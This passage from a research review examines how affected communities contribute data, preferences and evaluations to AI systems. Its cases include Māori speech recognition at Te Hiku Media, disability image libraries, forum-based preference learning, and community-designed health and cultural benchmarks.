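3. The lead consulted members, from 16 people in one organisation to 57 in another.
4. The organisation gathered about 400 images, spread as evenly as possible over some 20 sub-themes. The lead wrote down why each image was a good representation and marked up to five people or objects in it.
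5. A language model turned these explanations into prompts. Three image generators produced about 300 pictures from 100 of the prompts, and the lead rated each picture from 1 to 5.

A developer could use the images to adjust a generator, and the ratings to train a model that scores new pictures.

Some ratings depended on knowledge that an ordinary rater would probably lack. One generated picture showed a teacher of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The lead of the Kenyan short-stature organisation pointed out that a person could easily fall off that stool, a problem that a rater checking only for the presence of a stool would have missed. She said the stools her members use fold up and have a second step.

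The organisations also learned about their own members. At a workshop in Nairobi, blind people from the city worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. Their project lead had assumed that blind people did not farm, but when he visited rural areas he met many who did, and he added farming to the library. If Microsoft had consulted only the people at the workshop, its library would have had the community's approval but left out the farmers.

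The ratings are a weaker source than the images because they came from the project leads, so a model trained on one organisation's ratings would learn one well-informed person's judgment. The researchers also removed clearly offensive pictures before the leads saw them. This spared the leads some distress, but it left few examples of the worst failures for training a scoring model. Thieme and colleagues have not yet shown that the libraries improve any image generator, and they leave open how best to use the libraries.

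Consent took a lot of negotiation. The blind organisation's members decided to leave out photographs of strangers and to ask relatives and friends for permission. For pictures of children, its lead got guardians' approval through schools. The American organisation solved this more neatly by having adults donate photographs from their own childhoods.

Each organisation signed a contract that paid for its time and required it to publish its library openly. The leads worked on the project three days a week. Microsoft says that the communities own and manage the libraries, but once a library is public, ownership gives them little control over who copies it or why. An anthropologist at the company says in the same article that people should be able to change their minds about how others use their data. A member who regrets donating a photograph could have it removed from the library, but not from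 every copy or from models already trained on it.

### Māori speech and the right to refuse

Te Hiku Media, a radio station owned by five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, keeps much more control because it builds the models itself. It has archived broadcasts in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990, and began training software to transcribe them because transcribing by hand was so slow. When it asked the public for more recordings, it received hundreds of hours within ten days, according to The Spinoff, and then had to fend off companies that wanted them.

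*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) explains how the station develops its speech recognition. Language specialists transcribe and check recordings before engineers train the model on them. The engineers then measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The specialists read the model's transcripts, and both groups meet to decide whether the model is ready.

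The error rate fell from 27% to 10% over several versions. This is weak evidence for the value of community control, because the engineers also changed the type of model and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

The engineers built one version of the model to fix a fault that made it lose the second speaker in an interview, and this version had a better error rate. But the specialists noticed that it could no longer handle the local accent. Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions had spelt such words correctly, but the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish.

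The station withheld the model. The station would have tolerated another new fault, confusing the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either word. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori speech with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages. This solved the problem, and the error rate fell again.

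A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released a model that garbled the speech of the people it was for. The specialists could prevent this only because they knew the accent and had the power to stop the release. Their expertise is partly professional, so the case doesn't show that any Māori speaker would have done as well.

Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) explains that, under *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, the station regards itself as the caretaker of the recordings, not their owner. It does not release them openly, and it decides access requests according to Māori custom. Its licence requires any benefit from the data to go back to the people it came from and support the station's work for the language. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence for one of the station's tools forbids surveillance, tracking and using the tool to build other collections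 of Māori language data. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, everyone whose speech is in the training data consented, and contributors keep ownership of what they gave.

That article also quotes the view that information about a family or tribe belongs to all of its members, which complicates individual consent. A speaker can agree to the use of her own voice, but a story she tells may belong to her relatives too. The station's specialists can hold such material back, whereas a consent form signed by one person would not.

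The station rejects open publication, arguing that large companies have the means to benefit from open data and many indigenous people do not. But a phone maker that cannot use the recordings may produce an assistant that understands Māori badly. The disability organisations wanted every image generator to change, so they had good reason to give their pictures away. A benefit claimants' group that kept records of lost paperwork would also have to decide whether to share or restrict them. It might want to share them with chatbot developers but not with the benefits agency's fraud department.

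Te Hiku Media relied largely on public grants. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) describes how Google gave a university team unrestricted money to develop a synthetic voice in one region's dialect. Other tribes could adapt the design for their own dialects. A company can evidently pay for such work without taking control of it, but a community that depends on unsolicited gifts cannot plan far ahead.

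Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* notes that datasets are a financial asset, but companies seldom share the gains with contributors. It suggests paying contributors continuing "data dividends". An hourly fee rewards recording or labelling, while a dividend would also recognise that the recordings stay valuable. However, somebody would have to work out how much of a model's income comes from those recordings. The guidance also advises developers to tell people, before they take part, what they can and cannot influence.

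### Learning from what a community already accepts

Making a dataset takes months, and some people may find rating painful. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could be harmed by comparing hundreds of replies about bingeing. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to avoid asking anybody. They reason that online communities already show what they accept through the replies they vote for, answer or leave in place. Their method works like this:

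1. The developer collects a community's posts and the replies to them, and uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the developer can measure the distance between them.
2. For a given post, the software finds the most similar earlier posts, 150 of them in the main tests.
3. It scores each possible reply by how close it is to the replies those earlier posts received.
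4. It treats the higher-scoring of two replies as the preferred one.
5. The developer trains a model on these artificial preferences, using direct preference optimisation.

The score in the third step is a density, which is high where many earlier replies lie close together:

density(x) = (1/n) × Σ e^(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here n is the number of earlier replies, dⱼ is the distance from reply x to the j-th of them, and σ sets how quickly an earlier reply's influence fades with distance. An earlier reply at a distance of σ adds 0.61 to the sum, while one at 3σ adds 0.01.

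Gerard and Volkova first checked the method on seven Reddit forums where users' votes showed which of two replies they preferred. Users preferred the higher-density reply in 57% of pairs on a cooking forum, 72% on a history forum, and between those figures on the other five. Guessing would pick the preferred reply 50% of the time, and a reward model trained on people's preferences picked it between 65% and 80% of the time.

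So the method recovers part of what voters want without using their votes. In this test, the pool of earlier replies included both ones that voters had preferred and ones they had not, so the density measured how typical a reply was, and typical replies tended to be more popular. That is a problem for rare knowledge. If most people on a claimants' forum answer "just report the change" and only a few veterans mention keeping dated proof, the veterans' advice will have a lower density than a common misunderstanding of the rules.

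The main tests used communities with no preference labels: Russian-language groups that document a conflict, and three collections of posts about eating disorders from Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. Gerard and Volkova trained a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on each. Three AI judges compared its replies with those of other versions of the model on relevance and on authenticity, meaning how well a reply fitted the community's tone and style. The table shows how often they preferred the density-trained version.

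| Community | Against the unadapted model | Against a model shown examples in its prompt | Against a model trained directly on the community's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75% | 66% | 54% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Conflict documentation | 81% | 60% | 55% |

For the last comparison on Reddit, the paper's text gives 58.8%, but its results table gives 53.8%. The last column is the fairest test because both models were trained on the same posts. Most of the improvement apparently came from training on the community's posts at all, with the density method adding a little more.

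The AI judges agreed with the majority of three human experts in 78% of the cases that both assessed. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, so this is a reasonable result. But the experts were subject specialists, so the comparison does not show what forum members would have thought of the replies. The judges also did not score whether a reply would help anyone.

Authenticity is a dangerous training goal on a forum about eating disorders. If members trade tips on eating less, a reply in the same spirit will sound authentic, and the method will reward it. Gerard and Volkova say that the method reproduces a community's harmful norms and misinformation. They also describe a different failure, in a discussion of whether a weight-loss drug from certain pharmacies was safe. The software compared two irrelevant candidate replies and ranked the one recommending a low-carbohydrate diet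 higher. Neither was close to anything the community had written, so the ranking was arbitrary, but training would still have treated it as a preference.

The data also leaves out people who read but don't post, and members whom the moderators drove away. Some people who have recovered will have stopped posting, though they may know the most about what helps. Organised voting could distort the data further.

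Gerard and Volkova used public posts, worked with clinicians and had approval from an ethics board. They argue that using existing signals avoids the consent problems of asking people for ratings. It does spare people painful work, but someone who wrote about a relapse for other patients has not agreed to train a chatbot, and may object to that more than to a request for ratings. The paper recommends being open about how data is used, letting people opt out where feasible, and holding consultations before anyone applies the method to mental health forums. It describes the method as an analysis tool that is not ready for deployment without such safeguards.

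A more defensible use would be to show a community what the method has learned. Moderators and former members could read the highest-scoring replies, remove the harmful ones and add good advice that is too rare to score well. This would still require asking people, but they would review a few hundred replies instead of many thousands.

### Keeping groups apart in the reward model

A standard reward model pools everyone's choices, so a majority that knew nothing about lost paperwork could outvote claimants on dated proof. The main alternative goes back to *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, which applied the idea of a jury to labelling toxic comments. Its system learns to predict how each rater would label a comment from the rater's past labels and background. The person deploying it then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, or twelve people with half from the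 group under discussion. The software selects matching raters from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them. When content moderators designed their own juries, about 14% of the classifications changed.

The system's main advantage over a pooled model is that it makes the choice of jury visible. But each juror's verdict is a prediction of how a real rater would have judged a comment they never saw. If the original raters included few benefit claimants, the software has to reuse those few to fill six seats with claimants, and it cannot predict knowledge that their labels never revealed.

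Later work extends the idea to chatbots. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, so a developer can see when an answer divides people, but not who is on which side. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* weights raters so that together they resemble a panel drawn by lottery from the population. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of basic reward functions and estimates how much each one matters to an individual user from about ten of her choices. In a test, real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time.

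The simplest way to keep groups apart is to train one reward model for each group and add up their scores with weights:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … , where the weights sum to 1

Here r₁(x, y) is the first group's score for answer y to question x, and w₁ is that group's weight. In the example of dated proof, the claimants' own model scores answer B, which mentions the proof, 2.94 higher than A, while the model for people who had never claimed scores A 0.41 higher. The result depends on the weights:

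| Reason for the weight | Claimants' weight | B's score minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population, if one adult in ten claims | 10% | −0.07 |
| Equal weight for each group | 50% | 1.27 |
| Only the people whom the chatbot advises | 100% | 2.94 |

B wins once claimants have more than about 12% of the weight, compared with 18% of the labels in a pooled model. The threshold is lower because the separate scores preserve how united the claimants were. But if 30% of their labels were random, their score difference would shrink to 1.48 and they would need 21% of the weight. A group therefore loses influence when its raters are tired or confused, even if its members feel just as strongly.

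No dataset can supply the weights. Each row of the table follows from a different view of who has a claim on the chatbot. In the first row, the chatbot is a public matter in which taxpayers have an equal say with claimants, while in the last it is a service to its users. A developer that sets the weights alone still controls the decision, however many claimants it hired. It could instead agree the weights with a claimants' organisation before training and publish them, along with the questions on which they changed the answer.

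Personal reward models, which favour the answer each user would choose, are better suited to matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be, than to facts the user has yet to discover. A woman claiming for the first time may well prefer A because she has not yet lost a payment. A model fitted to her choices would learn to leave out the warning that experienced claimants would have given her.

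Separate models also need enough ratings from each group. Claimants include people who are unemployed, disabled or caring for relatives, and their experiences differ. Dividing them into smaller groups makes the members of each group more alike but leaves fewer ratings to train each model. The developer has to stop dividing at some point, and each model will still favor the majority view within its group.

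### Principles chosen by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let members of the public choose the written principles for training a model:

1. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who were broadly representative of the population.
2. Participants proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote.
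3. The researchers removed duplicates, favoured proposals that won support across the groups, and reworded them as principles.
4. They trained one model on these principles and another on principles that Anthropic had written, and compared the two.

About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in mathematics and language.

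The experiment showed that a company can turn the votes of a thousand people into a working model. OpenAI later ran a similar project, *Collective Alignment* (2025), in which it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules. In both cases, the company decided what to do with the results.

The general public is a sensible group to ask about a general-purpose chatbot, since nearly everyone may have to live with it, but it is a poor source of specialised experience. A panel of 1,000 adults would include about five people with a condition that affects one in 200, and a method that looks for agreement across large groups will favour proposals that everybody understands. One of the public's principles was that answers should be "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to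 people with disabilities". This is a decent principle and shows that a majority can care about a minority, but it would not help a model choose between two stools.

Communities can differ on which terms are respectful. In Microsoft's project, the Kenyan organisation preferred "people of short stature", while the American one preferred "people with dwarfism". A principle that only requires respectful terms doesn't specify which of these a model should use.

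Researchers at Google DeepMind consulted more specific groups in *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), which drew up rules for AI systems from discussions with historically under-represented groups in the United States. They still recruited people by demographic group, but a developer writing principles for a mental health service would learn more from people who have used one.

### What peer specialists and service users ask for

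For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) consulted people at a New Jersey organisation whose staff have themselves experienced mental illness, addiction or homelessness. These "peer specialists" help others with their health and with practical matters such as housing and benefits. The organisation was considering a language model that would recommend services.

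Sixteen peer specialists and ten service users took part, mostly in small online workshops of about an hour, and each received a $60 gift card. The two groups met separately so they could speak freely. The researchers used unfinished comic strips to explain what a language model does, what data it needs and how it learns from feedback, and asked about benefits, risks and remedies at each stage. This approach made the subject manageable for people who knew little about it. None of the service users had used generative AI in peer support, and half had never used it anywhere.

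Participants saw some advantages in a model that could turn an hour of scattered conversation into a short list of next steps, and could cover housing, money and health together. But they expected it to have little information about their lives. One specialist described recommendations for services in the next town when there was no bus. Another pointed out that advice to sleep eight hours is useless to someone who doesn't know where he will sleep that night. Participants also feared that a model would use words like "patients" and "compliance" instead of their own terms, "service users" and "choice".

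Several participants worried that in an emergency, a chatbot might call the police to protect its developer from liability, which in some situations would put the person in more danger. One specialist said the first question should be whether the person is safe, and described outreach teams that send a peer with clinicians to avoid involving the police.

The remedies participants proposed call for different methods. The rule against saying "patient" can go into the model's instructions. Bus routes and opening hours belong in a local directory that staff keep up to date, and participants suggested weekly reports and a record of who entered each item. Training a reward model on such facts would be wasteful because they change. Preference data would be more useful for judgments that are hard to write down, such as when to stop offering solutions and listen. Some requests were about how to use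 the model. One specialist wanted to use it only before and after meetings, so that nobody would type while a person was talking.

Participants also suggested training the model on real peer-support conversations, which would contain knowledge that official records lack. But those conversations may mention a person's immigration status, criminal record or medical history, and service users worried about who would see these details. They wanted to decide whether staff used the model at all, and for what. One service user was comfortable with storage for a short time but thought a year was too long. A specialist proposed offering two versions, one that keeps information about the user and a less helpful one that doesn't.

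These demands are hard to combine with training. If an agency deletes a conversation after three months, a model already trained on it will still retain what it learned. Experienced specialists could instead invent conversations based on many real ones, which would preserve much of the specialists' judgment without exposing anybody. Participants also proposed a library of prompts written by peer specialists, which would raise fewer privacy problems.

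The study has the usual limits of small workshops. The researchers recruited everyone through one organisation and found the service users through the specialists' own contacts, so people who had fallen out with the service were probably missing. Many of the quoted remarks come from a few specialists. Participants were also discussing a system that did not yet exist. Their warnings about buses and shelters are knowledge, because they have seen such advice fail, but their plausible prediction that a bad recommendation would make people distrust the specialist who passed it on needs testing.

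### From agreement to better outcomes

These projects show that organisations with no background in AI can produce usable data and that developers can build models that reflect a chosen group's judgments more closely. Most of the experiments measured success by agreement with a forum's votes, a jury's predicted verdict or an AI judge's assessment of authenticity. Te Hiku Media came closest to showing a benefit for the people served, because a transcript that spells local speech correctly is useful in itself. But nobody compared its model with one that outsiders had built from the same recordings.

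The New Jersey organisation would be a good place for a stronger test. It runs 15 wellness centres and could randomly assign each one either an ordinary model or one built with its peer specialists and service users. Both models should have the same local directory, so that the comparison does not just measure the value of up-to-date local information. After six months, researchers could count how many people had obtained the housing, food or benefits that the model recommended, and ask them whether they still trusted the specialist who had used it. With so few centres, the trial could detect only a large difference, so other peer-run organisations would probably have to join.

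## Evaluations designed with affected communities

Evaluation is probably the easiest way for affected people to contribute. They can test a finished chatbot just by asking it questions and judging the answers, whereas they need a developer's cooperation to change a reward model. A claimants' group could write fifty questions in an afternoon and try them on several chatbots the same week. Because the group chooses the questions, it may also find errors that the developers never looked for.

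### How a missing question hides a failure

Suppose the developer of a benefits chatbot tests it on 200 questions taken from official guidance, and it answers 95% of them well. None of the questions is about lost forms, because the guidance is written as if offices don't lose them. When people ask about a lost form, the chatbot gives good advice only 40% of the time and otherwise tells them to wait. If a fifth of real enquiries are about lost forms, it gives good advice in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84% of conversations, but fails most of the people who are about to lose a payment.

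A longer test of the same kind would not reveal the problem. With 2,000 questions drawn from the guidance, the margin of error would shrink from about three percentage points to one, and the developer would be more confident in the 95% figure. But if the test used ten questions from people whose forms had gone missing, at least three of the answers would almost certainly be bad.

### Police complaints in Chicago

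In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) recommend involving "lived-experience experts" in designing evaluations, collecting data and interpreting results. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* summarises five expected benefits of community engagement. People who disagree about a system can commit to a test in advance and accept its result. The public can also help to choose what to measure, explain a system's outputs, correct biased predictions and interpret findings. For example, if researchers treat falling healthcare costs as a sign of better health, patients could tell them whether costs fell because people stopped going to the doctor.

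For years the Chicago police department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a judge ordered it to release the full text to the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation that had sued for it. The institute organised hundreds of volunteers to read complaints and sort them into categories. Its data director and a data scientist from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group then trained a model on the volunteers' labels and used it to categorise the rest.

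According to HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), the police summaries often played down what people reported. Some incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. A model trained on the department's categories would have learned to undercount sexual assault, yet would have appeared accurate when tested against those same categories. The volunteers also noticed frequent complaints that the police had not responded to a missing-person report. Two researchers followed this up in an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

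This is good evidence for reading the complaints instead of relying on the police's labels. It is weaker evidence for the value of knowledge from lived experience, since a careful lawyer from another city might also have recognised a sexual assault in the text.

The recommendations as a whole rest on similar evidence. Matias and Price's perspective article draws on earlier literature, case studies and their own projects, not a new experiment. Price writes in the HRDAG essay that they hoped to show that participation strengthens AI science, so they had little reason to look for cases where it made no difference. The essay's conclusion that "the data are clear" goes too far. A developer could still reasonably follow the advice, because asking people takes little effort compared with the harm that missing a serious error could do.

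### A child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania

Matias and Price also draw on an audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool by HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the county is to remove each child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

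The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* gives the example of a family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. A caller has reported neglect of the five-year-old. But the county labels a whole household "high risk" if anyone in it scores at least 18 and any child on the report is under 16, and it investigates these households unless a supervisor overrides the default. The staff member who takes the call sees only the family's label, not the five-year-old's score.

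When the auditors applied this rule to records from 2010 to 2014, it labelled 33% of Black households high risk and 20% of other households. The county had not yet introduced the tool then, so the figures are estimates of what could have happened, as the ACLU of Florida acknowledges. The tool also relies on facts that parents cannot change. HRDAG (2023) reports that the ACLU and the US Department of Justice worried that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

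None of this shows that Black families were better off before the tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared reports made before and after the tool was introduced. Before, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months. The result for removals was similar when the researchers used a control group of reports that state law required the county to investigate anyway.

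Two of these researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have ties to the project. In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, they, Benavides-Prado and other colleagues had credited the tool's successful deployment partly to community engagement. Even so, the comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues is better evidence of the tool's effect than a simulation on older records. It is also compatible with the ACLU's audit, because the audit compared different ways of presenting the scores, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with staff working without it.

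Neither study addresses whether the agency's involvement helped, which parents would probably ask. The tool predicts what the agency will do, and Rittenhouse and colleagues also used later removals to count its errors. If the agency removed a child unnecessarily, a high score for that child would look correct.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that research on child-welfare algorithms, including design workshops with stakeholders, has consistently found that the algorithms focus on risk and ignore families' strengths. One study found that such tools used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when they could have assessed whether the agency's interventions worked.

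The audit is a good example of what outside experts can find once an agency shares its data. The auditors analysed only de-identified records, the model's weights and policy documents, so their work offers little evidence of what parents would add. HRDAG nonetheless presents the audit as a lesson in the value of involving the public.

### Samiksha and health questions in India

In 2025, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues gave people outside the research team much more of the work when they built Samiksha, a test of health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026). Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work, ran Samiksha with the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India.

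| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Topics | Five health organisations described what people ask about, and the researchers grouped this into eight themes and a catch-all |
| Questions | Fifteen data workers wrote 810, about 50 each |
| Scoring criteria | The organisations described good and bad answers, and the researchers reduced this to four criteria |
| Models | The researchers chose Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B |
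| Scores | Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions |

The data workers received 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation. The health organisations received nothing.

Many medical benchmarks use multiple-choice exam questions, which developers sometimes translate into Indian languages. Samiksha's questions are closer to what somebody might ask a relative. In one, a woman had her first child by Caesarean six years ago, and her family thinks it is time for another. She wants a vaginal birth this time and asks what could go wrong. In another, older women at home recommend breastfeeding straight after birth, but doctors at the hospital prevent it. An exam might ask when breastfeeding should start, and the World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth. The older women are therefore right, and a useful answer to Samiksha's question has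 to help a new mother disagree with her doctor.

The researchers did not write reference answers, partly because many of the questions have no single correct one. Workers marked each response "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note explaining each mark. They also compared responses in pairs and chose the one they preferred. They liked Qwen3 best and Llama least of the three models, though newer models have since overtaken all three.

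The communities' influence is much clearer in the questions than in the scoring criteria. The organisations had said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, reassure people without giving orders, and take account of their families. The four criteria reflect little of this, and any developer might have chosen them. The test allowed only one reply to each question, so a chatbot that asked for more information might have lost marks for an incomplete answer.

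The organisations also disagreed with one another. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic answer that directed people to a nearby clinic, and another wanted complete facts with references. Those that ran chatbots found that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer ones. A single helpfulness score does not show such differences.

The data workers were also a particular group. All were between 19 and 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had been to university. They know how people around them talk about health, but a pregnant woman in a village with no clinic might ask different questions. Hamna and colleagues also found that the examples they gave the workers influenced the questions they wrote. After seeing a question about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. Invented questions tended to be less urgent than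 real ones, so the researchers suggest adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums.

### What patients could add to physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, relies on the work of 262 physicians. They wrote criteria that a good answer should meet for each of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks answers against those criteria.

Expert assessment is clearly the better method for medical accuracy. Samiksha's workers said they found accuracy hard to judge, even when the researchers asked only for a general impression. Hamna and colleagues accept that experts should assess accuracy and safety with a separate rubric.

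HealthBench's physician-written criteria already go beyond facts and give credit for seeking missing context, which the Indian organisations had wanted. Patients would probably contribute most on what happens after they read the answer. One of Samiksha's example questions comes from someone who cannot speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything. A physician might write a criterion about finding another doctor, and a woman who had been in that position might add that the answer should not suggest a clinic where her family knows the staff.

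Affected communities might also want to measure something different from what researchers measure. *Using Arts-Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* reports that participants in east London with several long-term conditions were particularly interested in forecasting periods when they would be well, whereas researchers usually predict illness or future prescriptions.

Nobody knows how much difference such criteria would make. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of cancer-care tools, finds that most studies of participation measured whether people found a tool usable or acceptable, and that few examined fairness, accountability or trust.

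An inexpensive study could test directly whether HealthBench needs patients' input. Patients and physicians could separately write criteria for the same 100 conversations, and physicians could remove any of the patients' criteria that were unsafe. Researchers would then count the answers that met all of the physicians' criteria but failed an important one from the patients. If there were very few such answers, HealthBench would need little input from patients.

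### Students reporting on their own conversations

A chatbot's users know what they were trying to do, which a transcript may not show. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that collects this information along with the conversation. In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university used ChatGPT as usual. When a conversation seemed worth reporting, they described it, gave its purpose and outcome, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and shared a link to the text. They submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them.

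The average rating was 4.19, but the students failed to achieve their goal in about 23% of the conversations. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT had written was inaccurate, which the rating alone would not have shown.

Students reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and 12% of those without. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty, but that developers might mistake it for interest. That is plausible, though people also write more follow-ups when a task is hard, and coding had both many follow-ups and many failures.

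The pilot shows that the software works and that people will fill in the form. Because students chose which conversations to report, the pilot cannot measure how often ChatGPT fails them. The researchers designed the form and the categories of failure without the students, and say future versions should involve the community before data collection begins.

A larger problem for benefit claimants is that they can point out only the errors they notice. If a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant not to report a few extra hours of work, the claimant will probably give it a 5. The form would need a second part a few months later, with questions about whether the payment had arrived and whether the office had demanded any money back.

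### An audit of the tests themselves

Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined two existing evaluations. OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. They scored SimpleQA's questions from 0 to 2 on six signs of cultural narrowness: assuming a Western setting, relying on English sources, demanding one indisputable answer, crediting individuals over groups, omitting the Global South or framing it in colonial terms, and excluding oral knowledge.

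Their most convincing finding, which doesn't depend on a rubric, is that 117 of the 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and all 117 came from one contributor. Those 117 questions make up 2.7% of the test. Without Colombia, only 5.4% of the questions concern the Global South, so a simple count of countries would make SimpleQA look more diverse than it is.

The rubric scores are much less reliable. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 out of 12, where a higher score is worse. The team's own 50 questions, about subjects such as oral traditions and community knowledge, averaged 0.64. But every SimpleQA question received 1 point for its dependence on English sources, and none of the team's questions received any. That criterion accounts for almost nine tenths of the difference, and without it the averages are 0.78 and 0.64.

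According to the abstract, every SimpleQA question "requires English-language archival verification", but a score of 1 in the rubric means that the sources are mainly English and alternatives exist. Two people independently scored a sample of 52 questions and then discussed their disagreements. Their final agreement on two criteria, individualism and the Global South, was still worse than chance.

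Zahra and colleagues acknowledge the low agreement and say the rubric needs more testing. They add that it reflects their own commitments, that other rubrics would give different results, and that their 50 questions are no substitute for an independent comparison. They took the six criteria from the academic literature on evaluation, and people from the communities concerned might have chosen others.

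In a sample of 600 Chatbot Arena conversations, 76% were in English, while an estimated 26% of internet users use English. The sample comes from an early period of the site, but the gap is large enough to make the site's rankings a doubtful guide to how well a model would serve a Hindi-speaking patient.

### When membership is not enough

Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied how models describe nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani, whom people in Thailand call the Akha. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about a cross-border connection, and separately asked for an open-ended description of the same subject. One model answered yes when asked whether the Hani and Akha share a culture, but its description denied any such connection.

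DeepSeek-V3.2's answers in Chinese reduced a people to a single nation's minority, or did something similar, in 62.6% of cases, compared with 10.1% for GPT-5.1's answers in English. On a scale from 4 to 12, descriptions averaged only slightly higher when the model had answered the yes-or-no question correctly (8.50) than when it had not (8.35). A test with only factual questions would have missed the problem.

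To check the scores, the team recruited one reviewer for each ethnic group. At first, reviewers had to be either community members or trained in ethnology. The team began to require both after finding that membership alone did not reliably predict whether someone knew the relevant facts. People may know their own village's customs well without knowing how their language or history connects them to villages in Myanmar.

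This is the most serious complication for community evaluation because it comes from researchers who wanted community members' judgments and had to change their method. Sun and colleagues do not say how many members lacked the knowledge or how they measured it, so readers cannot tell how common the problem is. The missing knowledge is also a kind that people usually get from books. Community members might be much better at judging whether a description is insulting.

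Requiring evaluators to be both community members and trained ethnologists can also cause problems. Few people in a small upland community have studied ethnology, and those who have may see the community differently from their neighbours. A project could instead pair a community member with an ethnologist and record where they disagree. For a benefits chatbot, the developer could give raters a short quiz before asking them to judge whether advice is correct, but let every claimant judge whether the advice is clear or humiliating.

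### Can an AI judge stand in for the community?

In Samiksha, Hamna and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Sarvam-M score the answers that the data workers scored. The AI judges gave nearly every answer high marks. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the workers' scores, so they explained less than 2% of the variation in how the workers scored.

Inconsistent workers could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. If two workers' scores correlated at 0.3, a judge that captured everything they had in common could reach a correlation of about 0.55 with either of them. The AI judges did better at ranking the models. They agreed with the workers that Llama was the worst, although GPT-4o put Sarvam-M first and the workers preferred Qwen3.

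Sun and colleagues found much better agreement between their AI judge and nine human annotators: 0.75, where 1 is perfect. But the annotators worked from a detailed rubric and a reference card about each people, and the team based the AI judge's scoring on the same material. The lead researcher, who has lived experience of the region, compiled the cards, and people with community ties or regional expertise reviewed them. Samiksha's workers had four general criteria and their own experience.

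The two studies also used different models, languages and statistics. Still, the most likely explanation is that an AI judge can apply a community's standard once somebody has written it down in detail, and is much less reliable when the standard is unwritten. Even 0.75 does not prove the standard is right. Sun and colleagues point out that the people and the AI may share the same bias.

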